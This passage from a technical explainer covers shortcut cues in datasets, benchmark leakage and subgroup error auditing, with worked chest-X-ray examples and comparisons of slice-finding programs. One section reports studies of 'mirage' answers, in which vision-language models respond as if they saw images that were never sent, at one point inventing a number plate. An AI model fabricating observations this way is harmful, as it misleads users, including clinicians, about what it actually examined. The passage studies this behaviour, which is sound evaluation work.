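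This training raised the score on VSI-Bench, which asks about spatial layouts in videos, from 24.7 to 42.7. The test has patterns that are easy to learn, such as the answer "2" to more than half of its counting questions. On MMMU, a test of academic knowledge, training changed the score from 34.2 to 33.6, although GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the pictures, probably by using facts it had already learned.

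Patterns like those in VSI-Bench can make training look more useful than it is. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a video model on 10,000 questions built from the same templates as the test. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them.

### Answers about images that aren't there

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, found that leading models often don't mention that an image is missing. They wrote 200 questions about pictures in 20 categories, from chest X-rays to number plates, and sent them without any pictures. They tested 12 models, according to Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings*. On average, the models answered over 60% of the questions as if they could see a picture. When asked for a number plate, Gemini 3 Pro replied that it was "BYR 3342", from Texas. Telling the models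 to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most of them. GPT-5 judged the answers and counted as a mirage any answer that neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed uncertainty, even if it didn't describe a picture.

A second experiment measured how well four models scored on six benchmarks with and without the images. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy when the images were missing. The researchers give counts for three of the models on three of the benchmarks, which yield these accuracies (without images / with images):

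| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 43.8% / 61.5% | 44.9% / 63.5% | 32.1% / 68.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 43.9% / 65.5% | 49.2% / 65.9% | 37.9% / 77.8% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 47.9% / 76.0% | 49.6% / 68.0% | 44.6% / 81.0% |

Guessing would score about 20% on the first two benchmarks and 25% on the third, so the questions clearly give away answers. But the 70–80% figure overstates this effect because it includes lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 80% with images would keep 63% of its accuracy without them by guessing at random. Asadi and colleagues state that accuracy without images always exceeded the accuracy that images added. By their own counts, this was false for Gemini 3 Pro on the first two benchmarks.

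They also trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading models they tested, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This is a partial-input baseline in the original sense, a model trained on only part of the input. It is perhaps the strongest evidence in the study that a benchmark score can be a poor measure of how well a model reads images.

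GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks in the table when it was told that the image was missing and asked for a best guess. The cause of the drop is unknown, but testers who look for leaks by asking a model to guess may miss some.

Removing every question that a model can answer without the image also removes sound questions that the model guessed correctly. Asadi and colleagues dropped each question that at least one of the three models had answered correctly without the image, which removed 74–77% of each benchmark. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions, so this method would discard about half of a benchmark that had no leak. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images on the remaining MicroVQA questions, which is below chance, probably because the filter had kept many questions whose wording misleads the model.

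Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, offer an explanation for mirages. They prove that when the question already gives away most of the answer, the best model that ignores the image has a training loss only slightly higher than the best model overall. The gap equals the information that the image adds once the question is known. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so models are not penalised for answering without the right one. Adding such examples and training models to decline them reduced the mirage rate from 45–88% to 3–18%, but the models sometimes declined valid images too, in up to 25% of cases in one run.

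### Whether a model uses the leak

A model that can answer without part of its input may still use that part when it is available. The higher scores with images in the table show that the models do use them, and Asadi and colleagues don't claim that models never do.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this for language inference. They took examples that a simple model could solve from artefacts and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed, leaving the hypothesis alone. They edited 600 examples in all, including some from a related dataset. A model that relied only on the unchanged sentence would give its old answer and be wrong. A standard model trained on the full input got between 75% and 90% right for every change of label except neutral to entailment. It got 42% right on those, so artefacts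 may still have misled it there. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covers more tasks and datasets and finds that some models trained on full inputs do rely on such cues, depending on the task and the data.

A dataset may contain cues that give away the label even if a model trained on only part of the input fails to find them. Feng and colleagues hid the label in a pair of code words, one in the premise and one in the hypothesis, so that a model could read off every answer from the two sentences together but not from either one alone. Similar cues occur in real data. When they gave a hypothesis-only model the last noun of the premise as well, its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%. Given only the word "camera" from one premise, the model correctly labeled the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" a contradiction, apparently because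 children in the training captions tend to smile at cameras.

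## Measuring error in segments chosen in advance

An audit of the data shows which cues a model could use. To learn whether a trained model goes wrong when a cue misleads, a tester can split held-out data into segments and count the errors in each. Someone has to choose the segments first, and that choice limits what the test can find.

### Where the segments come from

The easiest way to define segments is by metadata, the information stored with each example, such as a patient's age or the hospital that took a scan. Splitting test results by these attributes is the standard approach in medical imaging, according to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), but it can't find a failure linked to something nobody recorded. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) adds that the failures that matter to patients don't always correspond to the metadata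 developers have.

An expert can list the subtypes that matter and label the test set with them. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues call this schema completion in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). Only the test set needs new labels, which saves work because training sets are usually much larger. They tried it on a network that detects hip fractures in X-rays with an AUC of 0.994. A radiologist sorted 643 fractures by their location and by how far the bone had shifted. The network found 98.1% of all the fractures, but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones and 91.1% of the 81 across the neck of the thigh bone.

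A second dataset, MURA, contains X-rays of limbs labelled normal or abnormal. A network trained on it had an AUC of 0.98 for images with metal hardware and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Hardware appeared in 11% of the abnormal images and joint disease in 43%, so the network did much better on the rarer segment. Of the cases of joint disease that a radiologist saw, the dataset's labels marked only 60% as abnormal. Wrong labels in the training and test data may therefore explain some of the low score.

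An expert's list of segments contains only those the expert thought of, and a new treatment can make it out of date. In error auditing, someone instead reads through the model's mistakes and looks for something they share. This takes less labelling, because only the suspicious segments need it. But the reader has to notice the pattern, and a rare segment may produce too few errors to form one. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also used a clustering algorithm to find possible segments, though a person still has to work out what the examples in each one have in common.

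### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

Their best-known result came from examining a model's errors. The model was designed to detect 14 conditions in CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. One is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. A radiologist noticed that many of the collapsed lungs the model missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then recorded which scans in the test set showed a drain.

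About 80% of the collapsed lungs had a drain. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

A patient with a drain has already been diagnosed and is being treated, while an untreated collapsed lung can kill. The model therefore did worst on the patients it could have helped most. Because they were a small share of the cases, the overall score was still 0.87, and a hospital that bought the model because of that score would have been badly misled about how well it detects untreated cases.

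### The medical algorithmic audit

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) combines these sources of segments in one procedure. The auditors define what the system is for, map what could go wrong, gather the data and documents, run the tests, and decide what to do about the results. To map what could go wrong, they use failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method that lists possible failures and ranks them by how severe, how frequent and how easy to detect they would be. When labelling is expensive, the auditors can use this ranking to label the segments with the worst possible consequences first.

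Auditors start with characteristics that most medical studies already report, such as age and sex. They then add segments specific to the task, such as the type of scanner or the presence of a drain, and finally any segments they find when reading the errors.

*Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) describes such an audit of a hip-fracture detector. On 400 X-rays, half of them showing fractures, the detector had an AUC of 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists. The auditors saw no serious problems when they split the results by age, sex or type of fracture. They could not check race, ethnicity or X-ray equipment because the hospital's dataset did not include them.

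A radiologist then reviewed the detector's ten errors and saw that abnormal-looking bones were overrepresented. Some of these patients had Paget's disease, which disrupts bone structure, and others had a badly deformed hip joint. The auditors went back through all 400 images and found six such cases. The detector got three of them wrong, an error rate of 50% against 2.5% overall. Rereading the correct cases was essential because errors alone don't show how often a model handles a feature correctly.

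Having radiologists read the same images also helps show whether a model does poorly on a segment because the model is weak or because the segment is hard. On subtle fractures, the radiologists' AUC was 0.982, slightly higher than their overall AUC, while the detector's was 0.964, lower than its overall AUC. This was the only type of fracture on which the radiologists beat the detector. However, the comparison includes only nine fractures, so it justifies collecting more but doesn't establish a difference.

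Liu and colleagues recommend treating all segment results this way, because small segments give little statistical power and testing many of them produces false alarms. If a larger sample confirmed the problem with deformed hips, the developers could exclude those patients from the detector's intended use. They could also retrain the detector, require a doctor to check its answers, or withdraw it.

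### Crossing the cue with the label

Even when we know which cue to suspect, the obvious way to split the data can hide the problem. In an invented test of 1,000 chest scans, 200 show a collapsed lung. The table shows how many scans a model gets right.

| | With a drain | Without a drain | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 152 of 160 (95%) | 12 of 40 (30%) | 164 of 200 (82%) |
| No collapsed lung | 8 of 20 (40%) | 741 of 780 (95%) | 749 of 800 (93.6%) |
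| All | 160 of 180 (88.9%) | 753 of 820 (91.8%) | 913 of 1,000 (91.3%) |

Overall accuracy is 91.3%. If a tester suspects the drains and splits the scans by drain alone, accuracy is 88.9% on scans with drains and 91.8% on scans without them. These figures look harmless because each combines a large cell, in which the presence or absence of a drain suggests the right answer, with a small cell, in which it suggests the wrong one, and the large cell mostly determines the result. A program that answered "collapsed" for every scan with a drain would also get 160 of those 180 scans right. Answering "not collapsed" for every scan without a drain would get 780 of 820 right, more than the model does.

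Splitting the cases by label alone gives an accuracy of 82% for collapsed lungs and 93.6% for the rest. This suggests that the model misses too many collapsed lungs, but it doesn't show which ones. The group with 30% accuracy appears only when the cases are split by both cue and label.

The model does badly in both conflicting cells. A collapse without a drain may be smaller than average and harder to see, which could explain the 30% without any shortcut. But this would not explain why the model also reports a collapse in 12 of the 20 scans that show a drain and no collapse. Its errors match the drain in both cells, since it misses collapses when the drain is absent and reports false ones when it is present.

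Two numbers summarise a table like this. One is worst-group accuracy. If acc(*y*, *a*) is the model's accuracy on test examples with label *y* and cue value *a*, then

WGA = min acc(*y*, *a*), taken over every combination of *y* and *a*.

Worst-group accuracy here is 30%. The other measure is the gap in accuracy between aligned and conflicting examples. The model gets 893 of the 940 aligned scans right (95%) and 20 of the 60 conflicting ones (33.3%), so the gap is 61.7 percentage points. A model that scored 30% in all four cells would have the same worst-group accuracy but a gap of zero, so the gap is the better sign of a shortcut. However, each of the two accuracies pools two cells and would mostly reflect the larger cell if their sizes were very different, so it's safest to publish the whole table.

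### Waterbirds and CelebA

Research benchmarks group examples by the same combinations of label and cue. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by pasting birds onto new backgrounds, which let them choose how many images each group contained. They also divided CelebA by hair colour and gender, and the language inference dataset MultiNLI by label and whether the hypothesis contained a negation such as "never". The table gives the test accuracy of networks they trained in the ordinary way.

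| Dataset | Cells | Smallest cell in training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4 | 56 of 4,795 (waterbirds on land) | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 4 | 1,387 of 162,770 (blond men) | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 6 | 1,521 of 206,175 (entailment with a negation) | 82.5% | 65.7% |

The same networks scored at least 99.9% in their worst cell on the training data. They had fitted nearly every exception, so a tester who split the training data by segment would have found nothing wrong.

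The averages weight each cell by its share of the training data. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images, so a network that misclassified all of them would lose only 1.2 points of average accuracy. Changes in training that have little effect on the average can therefore sharply reduce accuracy in the worst cell. When Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds for a single pass through the data, the average fell from 97.3% to 93.8% and worst-group accuracy fell from 60.0% to 6.7%. On CelebA, a stronger penalty on large weights raised the average by a point, to 95.8%, but lowered worst-group accuracy from 41.1% to 37.8%, so choosing between the two networks by average would have favored the one with lower worst-group accuracy.

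These figures also vary between research teams. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports worst-group accuracies of 69.1% on Waterbirds and 57.6% on CelebA for the same kind of network trained in the ordinary way. The two research teams used different rules for choosing the final model, which may account for much of the difference. A worst-group accuracy is therefore a property of a particular trained model rather than of the dataset.

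A developer who has no record of the cue can still split any labelled test set by label, with no extra annotation. In *Change is Hard*, Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models, using 20 training methods on 12 datasets, and compared rules for deciding when to stop training. They measured each rule against an ideal one that picks the model with the best worst-group accuracy on the test data. Stopping at the highest overall accuracy left worst-group accuracy 10.2 points below the ideal rule on average, while stopping when the model did best on its worst class left it only 2.4 points below. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, the gaps were 30.9 and 0.4 points. Splitting by label seems to avoid the worst choices, though it won't reveal what the cue is.

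### How many examples a segment needs

The 30% in the worked example comes from only 40 scans, so it needs an interval. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small segments. For an observed accuracy *p* on *n* examples, its ends are

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 12 right out of 40, the interval runs from about 18% to 45%. The simpler textbook interval, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), breaks down near the extremes. If a model gets 20 out of 20 right, the textbook interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if no doubt remained, while Wilson's runs from 84% to 100%.

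For collapsed lungs with a drain, 152 right out of 160 gives an interval of 90% to 97%. This is far above the 18% to 45% for collapsed lungs without a drain, so the difference is hard to explain by chance, though its exact size is uncertain. For the 20 scans with a drain and no collapse, the interval is 22% to 61%. This overlaps with 18% to 45%, so the test can't show which of the two conflicting cells is worse.

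In the hip-fracture audit, three errors in six cases give an interval of 19% to 81% for the error rate. Even the lower end is far above the overall rate of 2.5%. But the interval formula assumes that the segment was chosen before anyone saw the errors, and here it was chosen because of the errors, so the true uncertainty is larger.

A tester can also work out in advance how many examples a comparison needs. Suppose the true accuracies in two segments of equal size are *p*₁ and *p*₂. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each segment needs roughly

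*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

examples. If one segment has an accuracy of 95%, detecting a second one at 75% takes about 46 examples in each, detecting one at 85% takes about 137, and detecting one at 90% takes about 432. If the better segment is very large, its term nearly vanishes, and the smaller one needs about 37, 100 or 283. Forty collapsed lungs without drains are thus enough to catch a 20-point gap, but a tester would miss a 10-point gap more often than not.

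Collecting enough examples of the rare kind at random requires a large sample. In the invented test, 4% of the scans show a collapsed lung without a drain, so finding 100 of them would take about 2,500 scans. Looking for them deliberately is usually better. For the Waterbirds test set, Sagawa and colleagues could make more of the rare examples, and they put half of each class on each background. According to *ExMap* (2024), this gives 642 waterbirds on land and 642 on water. Sagawa and colleagues report a standard deviation of 1.9 points for a better-tuned network with a worst-group accuracy of 63.7%. If the test set had kept the proportions of the training data, it would have contained about 68 waterbirds on land, and the standard deviation would have been nearly 6 points. They could not make more blond men for CelebA, and the standard deviation there was 3.7 points, which implies a cell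 of about 180 photographs.

Intervals of this kind account only for random variation in which examples are in the test set. Accuracy also varies between training runs. When Yang and colleagues repeated ordinary training on Waterbirds with three random seeds, worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.7 points, more than twice the sampling error that Sagawa and colleagues report. Comparing two training methods therefore requires several runs of each, however large the test set is.

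Pathak and colleagues say that this kind of analysis is limited by its need for labelled subgroups and large samples. These limitations make each other worse, because each attribute a tester combines with the others divides the same examples into smaller subgroups.

### Good ranking at a bad threshold

Medical studies often report an AUC for each segment instead of an accuracy. The AUC depends only on how a model ranks cases, not on the threshold, the score above which the model answers "yes". A shortcut that leaves the ranking within a segment intact can therefore cause wrong answers there without changing the segment's AUC.

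Suppose a model scores a scan 0.2 if the lung looks healthy and 0.4 if it looks collapsed, then adds 0.3 if there is a drain. With a drain, healthy lungs score 0.5 and collapsed ones 0.7. Without a drain, they score 0.2 and 0.4. Collapsed lungs score higher than healthy ones within each segment, so both AUCs are 1. At a threshold of 0.45, however, the model raises a false alarm on every healthy lung with a drain and misses every collapsed lung without one, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%. No single threshold fixes both errors, because healthy lungs with a drain score higher than collapsed lungs without one.

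Something similar happened to the hip-fracture detector on 81 X-rays from Stanford. Its AUC was 0.980, close to the 0.994 in Adelaide, where it was developed. But at the 0.62 threshold chosen in Adelaide, it found only 75.0% of the fractures, compared with 95.5% there. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues judged that this drop would make the system clinically unusable in the new hospital. To raise the figure to 97.4%, they had to lower the threshold to 0.0001, which produced more false alarms.

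Liu and colleagues reproduce results for a system that screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. Its AUC was nearly the same for patients in Guangdong (0.949) and a Mexican group (0.950), but it missed 1.3% of the eyes that needed referral in Guangdong and 8.2% in the Mexican group. A segment's AUC should therefore come with its sensitivity (the share of positive cases found) and specificity (the share of negative cases cleared) at the threshold the system will use.

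An AUC also depends on which negative cases the positives are compared with. If a study compares every positive segment with the same pool of negatives, the overall AUC must equal the average of the segment AUCs, weighted by their shares of the positives. For the collapsed lungs, that average is 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 ≈ 0.91. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report an overall AUC of 0.87, so they probably didn't use the same negatives for all three figures. The difference between 0.94 and 0.77 is still large enough to matter, but part of it could come from comparing one segment with easier negatives.

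### How prevalence distorts comparisons

Precision, the share of a model's positive answers that are right, is a worse basis for comparing segments because it depends heavily on how common the condition is in each. In the invented test, 160 of the 180 patients with a drain have a collapsed lung, compared with 40 of the 820 without. A better model might have a sensitivity and specificity of 95% in both segments. Among patients with a drain, it would find 152 collapsed lungs and raise one false alarm, for a precision of 99%. Among those without, it would find 38 and raise 39 false alarms, for a precision of 49%. Its precision would differ by 50 points even though it does not use the drain.

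Precision on CXR14 was 0.90 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.60 for those without. Precision depends on prevalence, and four in five of the collapsed lungs had a drain, so we would expect some difference in this direction from any model. The AUCs don't depend on prevalence, so they are better evidence that the model handled the two groups differently.

Accuracy has the same weakness if a segment mixes both labels, which is why splitting the 1,000 scans by drain alone looked harmless. Once a tester splits by both the cue and the label, prevalence no longer affects accuracy, because everyone in a segment has the same label. Accuracy among collapsed lungs is then sensitivity, and accuracy among the rest is specificity.

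### Worst-group accuracy against precision

Worst-group accuracy measures the share of cases in a group that the model gets right, but not how often the model is right when it predicts a given class. Yang and colleagues compared it with worst-case precision, the lowest precision for any class, across the models they trained. On the datasets they plot, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision.

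This can happen in the invented test, where the original model makes 164 correct detections and 51 false alarms, a precision of 76%. Suppose the developers retrain it so that it no longer relies on drains, and it scores 80% in every cell. Worst-group accuracy rises from 30% to 80%. But most scans show no collapsed lung, so the drop from 95% to 80% in the largest cell adds many false alarms. The new model makes 160 correct detections and 160 false alarms, a precision of 50%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful a missed collapse is compared with a needless check.

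Yang and colleagues overstate the trade-off between worst-group accuracy and precision when they call it fundamental. Their evidence is a correlation across trained models, which doesn't prove that one must fall when the other rises. A model that scored 95% in all four cells of the invented test would have a worst-group accuracy of 95% and a precision of 83%, both better than the original's. Yang and colleagues also present calibration error, the mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy, as a case of the trade-off, because it too correlates negatively with worst-group accuracy. But a low calibration error is desirable, so a negative correlation means that the two measures tend to improve together. The trade-off with precision does seem common among the training methods available in 2023, so a developer who reports an improvement in the worst group should also report precision.

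## Searching combinations of recorded attributes

A tester who doesn't know which segments to check can have a program search for them. The program has to check combinations of recorded attributes, because some failures don't show up when attributes are checked one at a time. Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis (2021), in *Looking for Trouble*, built an artificial example with 50,000 records and ten attributes, *a* to *j*, each randomly 0 or 1. They trained a classifier to answer "yes" when *a*, *b* and *c* were all equal, then reversed the labels of half the test records where the three were equal. A classifier that had learned the rule perfectly would get 12.5% of all test records wrong, and its error rate would be the same among records with *a* = 1 or any other single attribute value. The rate would rise to 25% where *a* and *b* are both 1, and to 50% where *a*, *b* and *c* are all 1.

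### How many segments there are

With *n* attributes of *v* values each, the number of segments that fix *k* attributes is C(*n*, *k*) × *v*ᵏ, where C(*n*, *k*) counts the ways to choose *k* attributes from *n*. Twenty attributes with five values each give 100 segments that fix one attribute, 4,750 that fix two, 142,500 that fix three and about 3 million that fix four. The total for all *k* from 1 to 20 is 6²⁰ − 1, or about 3.7 quadrillion, because each attribute can take one of its five values or be left unfixed, and the case with every attribute unfixed is excluded.

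Most of these segments are nearly empty. In a test set of 10,000 examples, a four-attribute segment has 16 members on average and a five-attribute one has about three. Adding a condition can never make a segment larger, so once a segment falls below a minimum size, a program can prune (discard) it and every more specific segment inside it. Programs that find products people often buy together prune in the same way.

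No such simple rule works for error rates, because adding a condition can raise or lower them. In the artificial data, adding *b* = 1 to *a* = 1 raises the error rate from 12.5% to 25%, but adding *b* = 0 lowers it to zero. The three best-known search programs handle this problem differently.

### Slice Finder

Slice Finder, which Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) describe in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, looks for a few large segments that a person can easily understand. Its input is a table of test examples with the model's loss on each one. It first groups numerical attributes such as age into ranges. For each segment *S*, it compares the losses inside with those in the rest of the data, *S*′, using the effect size

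φ = √2 × (μ_S − μ_S′) / √(σ_S² + σ_S′²),

where μ is the average loss and σ² its variance. An effect size of 1 means that the averages differ by about one standard deviation. Segments above a chosen threshold then go through Welch's *t*-test, which checks whether chance could explain the difference:

*t* = (μ_S − μ_S′) / √(σ_S²/|*S*| + σ_S′²/|*S*′|).

Here |*S*| is the number of examples in the segment. A tiny difference in a huge segment can pass the *t*-test, so the program also requires a minimum effect size.

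The search starts with all one-attribute segments. It reports those that pass both tests, taking larger ones first, and adds another attribute only to those that fail. It stops when it has found the number of segments the user requested.

This rule keeps the output short but can stop the search too early. If each error in the artificial data counts as a loss of 1, the effect size is 0 for *a* = 1, 0.46 for *a* = *b* = 1 and 1.08 for *a* = *b* = *c* = 1. With a threshold of 0.4, which Chung and colleagues used in several experiments, the search reports the pairs and never examines the triples. When Pastor and colleagues ran Slice Finder with its default settings, it returned the six matching pairs. It found the two triples only after they raised the threshold to 1.65.

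Chung and colleagues also tried a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the data in two. A tree's segments can't overlap, and the tree was less accurate than the full search at finding errors they had planted. To save time, Slice Finder can run on a sample. On 1/128 of a census dataset of about 30,000 people, it ran about 100 times faster. The segments it found largely matched those from the full data, with an accuracy of 0.88.

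### SliceLine

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, replace the two tests with one score and guarantee that the program finds the highest-scoring segments. The input is again a table of attributes with an error for each example. The user chooses how many segments to return, a minimum size and a weight α between 0 and 1. The score of a segment *S* is

score = α(ē_S/ē − 1) − (1 − α)(*n*/|*S*| − 1),

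where ē_S is the average error in the segment, ē the average error overall and *n* the number of examples. The first term rewards a high error rate and the second penalises a small segment. The whole dataset scores 0, and the program returns only segments that score higher.

The invented test of 1,000 chest scans shows how the weight works. The model got 87 scans wrong, so ē is 0.087. If the tester includes the diagnosis as an attribute, four of the segments score as follows.

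| Segment | Scans | Error rate | α = 0.8 | α = 0.9 | α = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, no drain | 40 | 70% | 0.84 | 3.94 | 5.49 |
| No collapse, drain | 20 | 60% | −5.08 | 0.41 | 3.15 |
| Collapsed lung | 200 | 18% | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Drain | 180 | 11.1% | −0.69 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

At α = 0.9, the 200 scans with a collapsed lung rank above the 20 with a drain but no collapse, even though the error rate among those 20 is more than three times as high. At α = 0.95, the order reverses. SliceLine's default minimum size, the larger of 32 examples and 1% of the data, would exclude the 20 scans at any α. Examples that conflict with a shortcut are usually rare, so a tester looking for shortcuts should set this minimum as low as possible while keeping the error estimates statistically reliable.

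SliceLine can't return any segment at α = 0.5, the weight that Sagadeeva and Boehm call balanced and list as the algorithm's default. It returns only segments that score above 0, and at that weight the score simplifies to (*n*/2|*S*|) × (the segment's share of all errors − 1), which is never above 0. At 0.95, the weight used in most of their experiments, a segment must contain more than about 5.3% of all the model's errors to be returned, however high its own error rate is. A model with many small failures could therefore have several very bad segments that SliceLine would never report.

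The pruning relies on a segment's parents, which are the segments that each leave out one of its conditions. A segment can't contain more examples than its smallest parent, or more total error than the parent with the least. SliceLine uses these limits to calculate the highest score that the segment, or any segment inside it, could reach.

For example, female patients with a collapsed lung and a drain have one parent segment, all patients with a collapsed lung and a drain, which has 160 scans and 8 errors. At best, the female group would contain all 8 errors and have the minimum size of 32 scans, which would score 0.27 at α = 0.95. If the tester wants two segments and the second-best so far scores 0.82, the program can drop the female group and all its subgroups without counting their scans. Unlike Slice Finder's stopping rule, this pruning never discards a segment that belongs in the results.

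On a version of the census data with 32,561 people and 14 attributes, SliceLine checked combinations of up to three attributes in 5.6 seconds on a machine with 56 processor cores. With no limit on the number of attributes, it never took more than 68 seconds. Sagadeeva and Boehm also ran it on 192 million records of advertising clicks with 75.6 million distinct attribute values. Only 209 of those values were common enough to meet the minimum segment size, and a cluster of machines finished checking combinations of up to six attributes in about 42 minutes. On three other datasets, they had to stop at three or four attributes, so the guarantee covers only combinations up to that size. Two of these datasets had strongly correlated attributes, which left many large segments even after several conditions.

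### DivExplorer

DivExplorer, the program that Pastor and colleagues introduce in *Looking for Trouble*, prunes by size alone. The user supplies the attributes, the true labels, the model's answers, a minimum share of the data and a statistic *f*, such as the false-positive rate. The program lists every segment *I* above the minimum and calculates its divergence from the whole dataset *D*:

Δ(*I*) = *f*(*I*) − *f*(*D*).

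False-positive and false-negative rates suit a search for shortcuts because each is computed over examples with the same true label. Even a search over single attributes therefore separates examples by both cue and label. In the chest scans, it would find a false-negative rate of 70% among scans without a drain, against 18% overall, a divergence of 52 points. It would also find a false-positive rate of 60% among scans with a drain, against about 6% overall, a divergence of about 54 points.

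Pastor and colleagues applied DivExplorer to COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. In a dataset of 6,172 defendants, the score wrongly marked as high-risk 8.8% of those who did not reoffend. When segments had to contain at least 10% of the data, the worst was African-American men aged 25 to 45 with more than three prior offences, whose false-positive rate was 30.8%. In a follow-up, *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification* (2021), the same researchers lowered the minimum to 1.75%, about 100 people. The worst segment was then men under 25 with more than three prior offences, whose false-positive rate was 68%.

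To divide a segment's divergence among its attributes, DivExplorer uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. The contribution of an attribute value *x* to segment *I* is

Δ(*x* | *I*) = Σ_J [|*J*|! (|*I*| − |*J*| − 1)! / |*I*|!] × [Δ(*J* ∪ {*x*}) − Δ(*J*)],

where *J* runs over every subset of the segment's other values, including the empty one, and |*J*| counts the values in it. The formula averages how much *x* changes the divergence over every order in which the values could be added.

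Suppose a model's miss rate is 10 points above average for patients without a drain, 2 points above for portable scanners and 30 points above when both apply. "No drain" contributes 10 points if added first and 30 − 2 = 28 if added second, so its share is the average, 19. The scanner's share is the average of 2 and 20, or 11, and the two shares add up to 30. In the COMPAS segment with the 30.8% rate, prior offences contributed most, race came second and sex contributed little.

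DivExplorer took less than 20 seconds on an ordinary PC for five of six datasets, with a minimum size of 1%. The sixth took up to 150 seconds; it had only 1,000 records but 21 attributes. On the artificial data, DivExplorer found both triples in 4 seconds, while Slice Finder took 18 seconds at the higher threshold.

Pastor and colleagues also tested whether DivExplorer's output helps people find the segments most affected by errors. They planted a bias against defendants over 45 charged with misdemeanours in the training data, trained a network on it and asked 35 students to name those segments. Of the students who saw DivExplorer's results, 89% named the planted segment or one of its two attributes. Most of those who saw Slice Finder's results identified it only partly, because Slice Finder had reported the two attributes separately and stopped there. The size of DivExplorer's advantage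 is uncertain, because each group had about nine students and the planted bias was the kind of combination that DivExplorer is built to find.

### Newer versions

*SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) searches for segments with an unusually low or high AUC. To find weaknesses, it scores each segment by subtracting the segment's AUC from the AUC on all the data. The user can weight this score by the segment's size and by how evenly its labels are balanced. These weights also make pruning possible. A bound based on AUC alone rules out almost nothing, because any wrongly ranked pair of examples in a segment is itself a subset with an AUC of 0.

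Other recent work creates the attributes before searching them. Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025), in *HiBug2*, have a GPT model propose attributes, such as lighting or background, for a set of images and label every image with them. Their program then combines only segments kept from the previous round, discarding any with fewer than 10 images. This made the search 510 times faster than trying every combination. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) applies SliceLine to images in a similar way, with attributes such as how much of a person is hidden from view.

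*CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that repair software. It measures how each agent worked, for example how often it moved between reading code and editing it. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidate groupings, then finds groups of tasks with similar behaviour and similar results.

### Missing attributes and crowded results

Like data audits and splits by metadata, these searches can describe segments only in terms of the attributes they are given. *BehaviorBox* (2025) notes this limit for the early methods. Labels generated by a model help only if the model proposes the relevant attribute and labels it correctly. Finding segments that no recorded attribute describes requires methods that work from the inputs themselves.

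Overlapping segments can also fill the results with near-duplicates. Slice Finder's top three segments in the census data were married people (14,065), husbands (12,463) and wives (1,406), and the husbands and wives presumably make up almost all of the married people. DivExplorer can remove a segment if dropping one of its conditions barely changes the divergence. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, this cut one census list from 4,534 segments to 40. SubROC instead subtracts the highest score among a segment's broader versions from the segment's own score, so a narrow segment ranks highly only if the model performs much worse on it than on all of them. Even a short list needs a correction for multiple tests and a check on fresh data, because a search this large will turn up some segments that look bad by chance.

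Finding a high-error combination doesn't establish which attribute matters. Shapley values describe how errors are distributed, not which attributes the model uses. If two attributes always occur together, such as a hospital and its only scanner, each gets half the credit for the errors, even if the model responds to only one of them. A cue recorded as two attributes can therefore look half as important as it is.

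Among people with low incomes in the census data, the model's false-positive rate was 43 percentage points higher for married professionals than overall. The model may rely too heavily on marriage and occupation, but even a model that used every attribute sensibly would make more false positives in groups where high incomes are more common if it predicted high incomes more often there.

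## Finding segments that nobody labelled

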